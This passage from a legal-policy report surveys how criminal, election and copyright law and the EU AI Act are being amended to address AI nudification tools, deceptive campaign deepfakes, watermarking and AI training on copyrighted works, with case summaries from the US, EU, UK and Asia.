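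Some of the evidence it collects suggests that it would. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a single service provider withdrew. An audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. A few large, identifiable companies could therefore disrupt most of the trade, whereas the police would have to find its customers one by one.

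Other evidence is less encouraging. The model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people in 2025, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. In 2026 the watchdog Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women or put them in bikinis. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, although many probably wanted them for other purposes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, but neither had caught them beforehand.

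British law already applies to some of the intermediaries. Under the nudification offence, a site that stores a nudification tool for a user is immune only if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly on finding out. The word "thing" in the offence includes information in electronic form, which seems wide enough to cover a model's weights. A site like Hugging Face would therefore have good reason to act on a complaint about a particular model. But the offence expressly extends abroad only to British nationals and organisations, so a foreign supplier with no presence in the country would be hard to prosecute.

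It is too early to judge any of these laws by convictions. In December 2026, the British creation offence was ten months old, the tool offence was five months old, and the FTC had been enforcing the American removal duty for less than seven months.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The EU already had a horizontal AI statute when the Grok pictures appeared, but it did not clearly forbid them. Its list of banned practices did not mention sexual images. Its transparency rules require labels on deepfakes, but a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues already know the picture is fake. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights. A regulator could have argued that millions of sexualised pictures were such a risk, but xAI could have disputed that.

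In July 2026 the EU therefore amended the Act, among many other changes, to ban AI nudification apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission. A company that breaches one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This weakens the argument that a horizontal statute will cover harms its drafters did not foresee, because they could have foreseen this one. Reddit users were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and an app called DeepNude was generating fake nude images of women by 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Legislators should not expect general duties to settle the legality of an unfamiliar harm if those duties did not clearly settle the legality of one that newspapers had covered for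 years.

The amendment also shows how a horizontal statute can help. Because the Act had already created a regulator, set penalties and defined an AI system, the EU could add one prohibition and have it apply in 27 countries within a year of the scandal. Britain moved even faster, for a similar reason. Both the EU and Britain had a suitable bill in progress, and Britain had also already enacted an offence that needed only a minister's signature to take effect.

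Criminal law is still needed because the ban is aimed at AI systems and the companies responsible for them, so the man in the office cannot be imprisoned under it. A separate EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making forged sexual images and then making them accessible to the public without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to criminalise making such an image and keeping it private, which has been a crime in England since February.

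## Amending election law: deceptive campaign media

A fake campaign video works mainly by deceiving people before they vote, whereas a fake nude picture humiliates the woman in it even if nobody thinks it is real. Election law already regulates what campaigns publish and when, so it is a natural place to address fake campaign videos.

By March 2026 more than half of American states had passed laws on deceptive AI-made campaign media, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Some require a label. Others ban distributing the material near polling day, often with an exception for labeled material.

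### Five bans compared

With either amendment, a legislature has to decide how long before the vote the rule starts to apply, what the person spreading a fake must know or intend, and whether to exempt satire. It must also decide whether to bind the people who spread fakes, the platforms that carry them or the companies whose tools make them. All five laws below bind the people who spread fakes.

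| Law | When the ban applies | What it forbids | Who can act on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days before an election, in the original text | Spreading a realistic fake of somebody without their consent, to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors, the person shown, candidates |
| California, AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days before an election and, for some material, 60 days after | Spreading a realistic fake that is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | Officials and anybody who receives the fake |
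| Hawaii, Act 191 (2024) | From February of an election year to the general election | Recklessly spreading an unlabelled realistic fake despite the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Prosecutors, the campaign regulator, the person shown, candidates, voters' groups |
| South Korea (2023) | 90 days before an election | Campaigning with AI-made video, pictures or sound that is hard to tell from reality | The election commission and prosecutors |
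| Singapore (2024) | From the formal start of an election to the close of polls | Publishing online election advertising that contains a realistic digital fake of a candidate | The returning officer and prosecutors |

South Korea uses both kinds of amendment. Campaigners must label realistic AI-made material earlier in the campaign, and in the last 90 days they may not use it even with a label. The maximum sentence is seven years. The ban covers even a candidate's own avatar, such as the one Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used in the 2022 presidential race.

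Singapore's ban is much shorter, lasting 18 days in the 2025 general election. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order a platform to remove a fake. A candidate who complains that a recording is fake, knowing it is real, also breaks the law.

In both countries, officials applying the ban have to decide whether the event shown happened and whether the fake looks real. They don't have to guess how it would affect the vote. California and Hawaii made the likely effect on the candidate or the voters part of the test, which caused them trouble in court.

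### The platform law and Section 230

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American who makes political parodies, posted a fake Kamala Harris advert in which a clone of her voice said she was the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California passed two laws soon after Elon Musk shared the video. AB 2839 targeted people who distribute fakes, and AB 2655 targeted large platforms. Kohls sued, and X, Rumble (a video platform) and the Babylon Bee (a satirical website) brought their own challenges.

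AB 2655 required platforms to let Californians report deceptive election material, and then to remove or label it. Platforms also had to look for copies using "state-of-the-art" techniques, which the law did not define. In *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding what to remove is part of publishing, so the state could not penalise a platform for deciding wrongly.

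The judge also thought compliance nearly impossible, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several of the challengers. A platform would have needed to know what at least 866 candidates, and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials, had or had not said.

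Section 230 does not stop Congress from imposing such a duty on platforms, as Congress did for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. State legislatures have much less power to do so.

### How the First Amendment applies

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, California's law on deceptive campaign media, on free speech grounds in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Five months later, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii blocked Hawaii's Act 191 for much the same reasons in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

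In American courts, a law that restricts speech because of its subject is *content-based* and must survive *strict scrutiny*, which means the state must prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Both laws were content-based because they singled out material about elections. AB 2839 also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. Hawaii's law covered fakes that changed votes in either direction, but the Hawaii court doubted that this would make much practical difference, because people don't sue over fakes that win them votes.

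The states argued that deceptive fakes resemble defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. But defamation and fraud normally require actual harm, and the new laws required only a likelihood or risk of it. The Supreme Court had also established in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that a lie does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is a lie. The defendant in that case had falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor.

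Both courts accepted that protecting elections is a compelling reason. The California court cited robocalls that used an imitation of Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

The states failed the requirement to use the least restrictive means. The courts suggested fact-checking, public education and enforcing existing laws instead. Hawaii's expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot fakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources than a ban. The court replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii also offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate, even though the challengers pointed out that it was already illegal to knowingly publish false information about when and where to vote. A legislature that had compared existing offences with the harm before drafting could at least have responded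 to this objection.

This part of the reasoning is the easiest to question. Fact-checkers can answer a fake that circulates for a month, but they have little chance against one that appears the night before the vote. The two sides' experts disagreed about how well corrections work, which hurt the states because they had the burden of proof. A ban lasting a few days would fit the problem better than Hawaii's nine months, but courts might still reject it. In Mills v. Alabama (1966), the Supreme Court rejected a ban on election-day newspaper editorials, though Alabama had defended the ban as protection against last-minute charges that nobody could answer.

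Courts ruled against both laws even though they allowed labelled content. AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Hawaii's law required the label to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters as large as the largest text, and an edited clip also needed a reference to the original.

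Both laws were also too vague. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might please her supporters and put off everyone else, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her "electoral prospects". California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

### The drafting choices that failed

Hawaii's Act 191 defined "advertisement" to include almost any communication that supported or opposed a candidate, and it covered material made with any "digital technology" and sent "by any means". The state's lawyer conceded that it applied to a private message seen by one person. The law had no requirement similar to dishonesty in fraud law to narrow this technology-neutral wording, so it applied to a woman with 7,500 Facebook followers who wanted to post a picture of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

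California's law let anyone who received a fake sue, even over a repost, and the court thought this would invite malicious lawsuits. The judge suggested punishing only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only provably false claims about the time, place or manner of voting. The judge also suggested allowing only candidates who have suffered real harm to sue.

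A law drafted along those lines would have a much better chance, but much of it would duplicate existing law, and prosecutors cannot always win convictions under that. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission did succeed in fining him $6 million under telephone law, for disguising where the calls came from.

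### Which laws survive

Minnesota's deepfake ban is still in force, largely because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Mary Franson, a state legislator challenging the ban, undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after it passed to ask for an injunction.

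Kohls was a challenger there too, and he lost for a different reason. According to FindLaw, the trial judge decided that his videos were parodies that nobody would take for real, so the ban did not apply to him and he had no right to challenge it. California had argued that a voter might believe his Harris video, which helped him show that its law did apply to him. A state can therefore make its ban harder to challenge by interpreting it narrowly.

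In the Minnesota case, the judge struck out the state's expert declaration, which contained citations that AI had made up, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The appeal court later refused a rehearing, and the case was on hold for possible coordination with a similar one brought by X. The trial judge dismissed part of X's case but let its free speech claim continue.

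California's laws are still on the books. The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the people who sued. The state has promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service covered by Section 230, but that promise ends if the Ninth Circuit sets aside the judgment. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The issues listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief all concern AB 2655, so a win for California on appeal would not restore AB 2839's ban on distributing fakes.

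Modest labels on paid campaign adverts are probably the safest option for other states. In Citizens United (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring election advertisers to say who paid for their adverts. The California court refused to extend that reasoning to satirists, and held that even a rule that only requires disclosure faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. A state would have a stronger case for labelling a campaign's own advert than a comedian's video, but it could still lose.

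### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI heavily in the November 2026 midterms. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, so the multiple is large mainly because so little spending was counted that year. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the adverts.

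The $187 million was spent promoting adverts made with AI, whether or not they deceived anybody. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. It also reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. The count does not measure how many people saw the videos, and it stops about three weeks before polling day.

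Many of those videos probably did not need a label. Congress had not required one, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule about AI, saying that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied regardless of the technology. State laws typically cover realistic fakes of real people, so a video of an AI-generated family at a kitchen table needs no disclosure. Texas has had a criminal ban on election deepfakes since 2019, but it covers only videos published within 30 days of an election. The 70% is therefore not a rate of lawbreaking, and calculating one would require checking each video's content, date and state.

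### Whether fakes and labels change minds

Christopher Lucas, a political scientist who testified for the challengers in both states, said that studies find deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. He is a hired expert, but his published research is consistent with his testimony. In an experiment he ran with Barari and Munger, people who read about an invented political scandal were about as likely to believe it as people who saw a deepfake of it. California's expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is "limited", as Alliance Defending Freedom notes. Hawaii's experts cited studies in which fakes left viewers uncertain and less trusting of news, which could matter even if few people believed a particular video.

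None of this establishes what a well-timed fake could do in a close race, because experiments usually show a clip to volunteers when no election is imminent.

The evidence for labels is not very encouraging either. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that labels like those some states require made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the advert. That would give campaigns a reason to leave labels off even when their use of AI is harmless. The psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes with warnings attached and found that the videos still influenced some viewers who accepted that they were fake.

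Labels and bans also do little about what Curl and Rozenshtein call the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains when public awareness of deepfakes lets him dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Singapore's penalty for false complaints addresses a small part of this problem, but only when a candidate complains officially.

### Marking the material when it is made

Election law rarely applies to the developer of the model used to make a fake. Hawaii's Act 191 exempted "a developer or provider of any technology used in the creation" of deceptive media. An exception to this exemption covered online services that knowingly set out to deceive residents, but it did not mention developers. When developers are exempt, a state has to pursue each campaign, prankster or foreign account separately, after the video is out.

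Horizontal statutes are meant to fill this gap by making developers mark everything their systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, but for evident satire and fiction they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This avoids the problem with California's oversized disclaimer. These duties began to apply in August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market got a few extra months to start marking output.

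California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same month, covers systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. Because the visible label is optional, a campaign that wants to deceive people will decline it. South Korea uses both approaches. Its general AI act requires companies to label generated material, and its election law regulates the people who campaign with it.

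Marking has advantages over an election ban. It works all year, and no official has to predict how voters will react. A duty that covers every synthetic picture would also avoid singling out political speech, though a developer could still object that the state was compelling it to speak. Without a legal duty, companies have little reason to mark their output. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because they might have reduced its use.

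Fábrega and colleagues compared 43 American and EU bills and laws from 2022 to early 2025 with what the technology can do, and found important mismatches. Only seven of the documents had been enacted, and six of the 43 did not define AI. The researchers warn that every marking and detection tool, present or future, has serious technical limits.

How well marking works depends on how the fake is made and delivered. If a campaign makes a video with a popular commercial tool and posts it unchanged, a platform that checks for the hidden mark can tell viewers where the video came from. California will require large platforms to show such information from January 2027. If the campaign uses a model with published weights, it may be able to switch the marking off. A robocall cannot display a warning, so marking would not have helped the voters in New Hampshire, but it might have helped investigators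 trace the recording.

Even a perfect mark would show voters only that AI made the video. A video with a harmless AI-generated kitchen table would carry the same mark as one with a fabricated monologue. A genuine clip with a misleading caption would carry no mark. A narrow offence of lying about how, when or where to vote is therefore still worth having, and it need not mention AI.

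## Amending copyright law: training data and outputs

Copyright law restricts copying, so it can apply before a model has any users, when the developer copies millions of works to train it. Criminal and election law mostly apply later, once a user does something harmful with the model.

Suppose a developer downloads a novel along with a huge number of other texts. It stores the file, cleans it up and runs it through the model, whose weights change slightly with each passage. Later, a user asks the chatbot for the novel's opening chapter. The novelist might complain that the developer copied her book to train the model. She might also complain that the finished model contains a copy, or that the chatbot's answer is a copy.

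The developer's intent hardly matters to either complaint. Copyright infringement is mainly a civil wrong, and someone who makes an unauthorised copy is normally liable even if they believed they were allowed to. The novelist therefore doesn't have to prove what any engineer foresaw, but she does have to show that the developer copied her expression, because copyright does not protect facts, ideas or a general style. A chatbot's new ghost story does not infringe her copyright merely because it is written in her style.

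Most of the argument about training is over exceptions, which allow copying without permission. All the main ones are older than ChatGPT.

| Law | What people may copy without permission | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, section 107 (1976) | Anything, if the use is "fair" | A court weighs four factors, including harm to the work's market |
| UK, section 29A (added in 2014) | Works they can lawfully read, for analysis by computer | Non-commercial research only |
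| Japan, Article 30-4 (2018) | Works they do not use for anybody's enjoyment of the expression | The use must not unreasonably harm the owner |
| EU, Articles 3 and 4 (2019) | Lawfully accessible works, for text and data mining | Owners can opt out, except where research bodies do the mining for science |

### Fair use in the American courts

The American statute requires judges to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A defendant has a better chance if the use is *transformative*, which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and does not replace the original.

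In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, which he held was not fair use.

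Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Anthropic was paying for how it got the books, since it had already won on training, so Mills overstates the settlement's reach in calling it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

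Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district court also ruled for the developer in Kadrey v. Meta, but with very different reasoning. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never repeated a sentence of theirs. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria expected it to defeat fair use in many cases, but the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised it. He said his ruling meant only that they had "made the wrong arguments".

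The first appeal ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each containing a question and several passages graded by relevance. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

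In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, so its use was not fair.

Rights holders hope the *Thomson Reuters* ruling will help them against chatbot developers. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states their view. Mills reads the decision as excluding fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging, but the court's summary of its holding is narrower. Ross's tool did not generate new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case.

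*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points to two more differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. A novelist should therefore find it easier than Thomson Reuters did to show that her work is creative, but harder to show that a chatbot replaces it.

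The decision also has critics on the other side, including Authors Alliance, whose *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea. Fair use can still help a copier in the same court. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend UpCodes' use of copyrighted technical standards and found that use transformative.

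Fair use is an open standard, so Congress did not have to foresee AI for it to apply. That is an advantage, but nobody knows how the standard applies until a court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross shut down its service the following year. The appeal ruling came more than five years after the shutdown and did not end the case.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is much clearer for developers. It lets them copy a work for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. A developer can therefore copy a novel to analyze which words tend to follow which, even commercially, and the copyright owner cannot opt out. The drafters described a purpose without naming a technique, so the rule covered large language models as soon as they appeared.

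Generative models make that purpose harder to identify, because a developer may analyse pictures so that users can enjoy very similar ones. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that the exception does not apply if a developer trains a model on one illustrator's work in order to reproduce her creative expression. It also may not apply if the copying undercuts a database that the owner sells for analysis.

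Article 30-4 gives little protection to a company whose chatbot fetches articles and repeats them to readers. Three of Japan's largest newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025, alleging that it does this.

### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Whether this is a fair compromise depends on which reservations a machine can read.

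Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in a dataset made by LAION, a non-profit organisation whose data developers have used to train image models. The agency selling the picture had a notice in ordinary English on its website forbidding automated downloads. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that this was not a valid opt-out, because software could not reliably interpret such a notice in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. A language model can now do so easily, so the same notice might be a valid opt-out today. The law's drafters kept its wording neutral, but what counts as a valid opt-out changes as the technology improves, and website owners cannot easily tell when.

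Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the opt-out but says it needs standardised signals and clear criteria for when they count. He also argues that restricting training is not the only way to protect creators, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. Meta paid for his research, and he treats restrictions on training mainly as a cost to the economy. His point about outputs is still a good one, but copyright would not help a novelist whose market is flooded with AI-generated ghost stories that are original.

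### Songs inside a model

Some works appear so often in training data that a model learns to repeat them almost word for word. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce when asked. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, holding that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was itself a reproduction. The court found that the mining exception could cover copies made to prepare the training data, but not lyrics that remained in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users had asked simple questions and had not supplied the lyrics themselves.

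GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against the American music generator Suno. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six German songs without authorisation. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, the court found infringement at every stage: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy.

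Suno took the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions, so it did not have the lawful access that the mining exception requires. The German court applied American law to the training in the United States and spent thirty pages on fair use. Both Munich rulings come from a trial court, and higher courts may disagree with them.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google. Like Company runs Hungarian websites and says Google's Gemini chatbot reused its articles. It relies not on copyright in the articles but on a separate right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over online uses of their publications. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges don't have to follow it and have not yet ruled.

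According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on the articles at issue. He answers them anyway and says that the mining exception generally permits training. The directive's definition of mining, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), is broad enough to allow this reading, since it covers "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information.

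Szpunar is stricter about answers based on pages a chatbot has just fetched. The chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but it can infringe the publisher's right if it got round a paywall or another technical barrier, or if its answer copies the article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has no credible and effective measures to prevent it. This test is close to the "all reasonable steps" defence in Britain's nudification offence, but Szpunar reached it by interpreting an existing right.

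According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company's own example probably fails Szpunar's test. In 2023 one of the company's sites reported that a Hungarian singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a special pool measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and said that critics feared for the environment. None of this was in the article, and a pool that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Because Gemini invented these details instead of copying them, the publisher's right provides no remedy for the false report. Szpunar writes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

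The opinion faces economic objections from both directions. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and says that no competition authority has found that publishers can really bargain with Google. If he is right, the opt-out is weak too, because a small news site can hardly refuse a company that sends it most of its readers. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* raises the opposite concern, warning that a rash decision could push Europe towards paid licences and AI services sold by foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the money.

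### Britain's missing amendment

The British government has twice proposed a copyright exception that would cover commercial AI training. In 2022 it proposed letting anyone mine copyrighted works for any purpose, but dropped the plan the next year after musicians and publishers objected. In December 2024 it proposed an exception with an opt-out for rights holders, similar to the EU's. Only 3% of respondents to its online questionnaire supported this option.

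Peers then tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which also contained the new offence of creating intimate images, to make developers disclose what they had copied. The Commons repeatedly rejected their amendments, and peers eventually settled for a duty on ministers to publish a report. In March 2026 ministers reported that they no longer had a preferred option. UK copyright law still has no specific exception for commercial training.

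Developers can avoid much of the effect of these British restrictions by training their models in another country. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image model, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. That claim relied on provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 that Parliament wrote with objects such as pirated records in mind.

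In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a downloadable model could be an "article" under the 1988 Act even though it is intangible. But she held that this model was not an infringing copy, because it had never stored Getty's photographs. Forgery law had failed against the Prestel hackers for a similar reason, when the Lords decided that a password held for a moment was not "stored". In both cases the court could adapt the old law to a new kind of object, but only if the object kept the information.

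The Freelance says that the Suno judgment directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The two courts reason differently about what a model is, but part of the conflict comes from differences in the evidence. The Munich judges had songs that the models had reproduced, whereas Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its pictures. Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the legal point in December 2025.

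### An early law on computer-made works

The 1988 Act also contains one of the first attempts anywhere to legislate for AI. Section 9(3) covers computer-generated works, which the Act defines as those generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and copyright lasts for fifty years. The minister introducing the bill told peers that no other copyright law in the world had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Ireland, India and New Zealand later adopted similar rules.

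The definition still describes the technology reasonably well, but the rest of the rule assumes that one person is obviously behind each work. If someone types "a fox in the snow" into an image app, the user, the app's maker and the company that trained the model have each made some of the arrangements. In the best-known British case on the section, a 2006 dispute about a computer pool game, the judge held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. That ruling might favour the developer, but someone who writes a long and careful prompt contributes more to a picture than a player who only takes a shot.

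A deeper problem is that copyright now requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. If the woman's prompts contribute enough creativity, she is a human author and doesn't need section 9(3), but if they contribute none, the picture may not be original enough for copyright. In 2024 the government proposed abolishing the protection in section 9(3) unless someone could show that it was beneficial. Parliament has not repealed it, and the courts have rarely applied it.

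Parliament was more successful two years later when it left "computer" undefined in the Computer Misuse Act. Section 9(3) names no technique either, but it includes a now outdated guess about how people would work with machines.

### What the AI Act adds

An owner cannot enforce copyright against copying she doesn't know about. In the United States, authors have sued developers, demanded their internal documents, and learned from them which books the developers had used, but few people can afford such a lawsuit. Getty could not show where the training took place, and Like Company could not show that its articles had been used in training.

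The EU supports its copyright law through a horizontal statute, the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The Act also imposes duties on technical documentation and safety, but the copyright policy and training summary are required even for most open models that are exempt from the documentation duties. These two requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

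A recital to the Act says that the copyright policy must cover training anywhere in the world. Lawmakers did not want developers to gain an advantage in the EU by training under looser rules abroad, which is the problem Getty faced. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and it is unclear how far EU copyright law can govern copying in California. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* predicts that the Like Company judgment will affect how the Act's duties apply.

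The summary reveals less than many authors hoped. In its template, the Commission asks most developers to name the largest datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer. A novelist cannot use the summary to look up her book, and a small site about Lake Balaton could easily fall outside the top 10%. The Commission can check that a summary exists and is complete, but it does not review individual works, and the Act gives the novelist no claim for compensation.

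Even so, Article 53 imposes duties on developers, which another exception to copyright could not do. An amendment could have imposed the same duties, and British peers tried to pass one. The EU could add these duties more easily because it was already writing rules for the developers of general-purpose models and creating an office to supervise them.

### Voices and faces

Copyright protects a recording of a singer but not the sound of her voice. American law expressly allows a new recording to imitate an old one. Two voice actors accused the company Lovo of cloning their voices, and in July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them sue under the state's law on commercial use of a person's identity. But he rejected their argument that the cloned voices themselves infringed copyright.

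Tennessee, which has a large music industry, has protected people's names and likenesses since 1984. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended that protection to voices. The Act defines a "voice" as any sound, real or simulated, that people can readily identify as a particular person's. Because this definition is technology-neutral, it can cover a human impressionist in an advert, so the Act needs its exceptions for news, comment and satire where the First Amendment protects them.

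The ELVIS Act also applies to companies that supply tools, but only if a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It therefore usually does not cover general-purpose speech models, just as Tennessee's later law on sexual images does not cover general-purpose image models.

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to its Copyright Act, starting in March 2026. The draft would let anyone, famous or not, object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent. The right would last until fifty years after their death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Copyright law is an odd place for this right because a face is not a creative work, but platforms already have procedures for removing material that infringes copyright.

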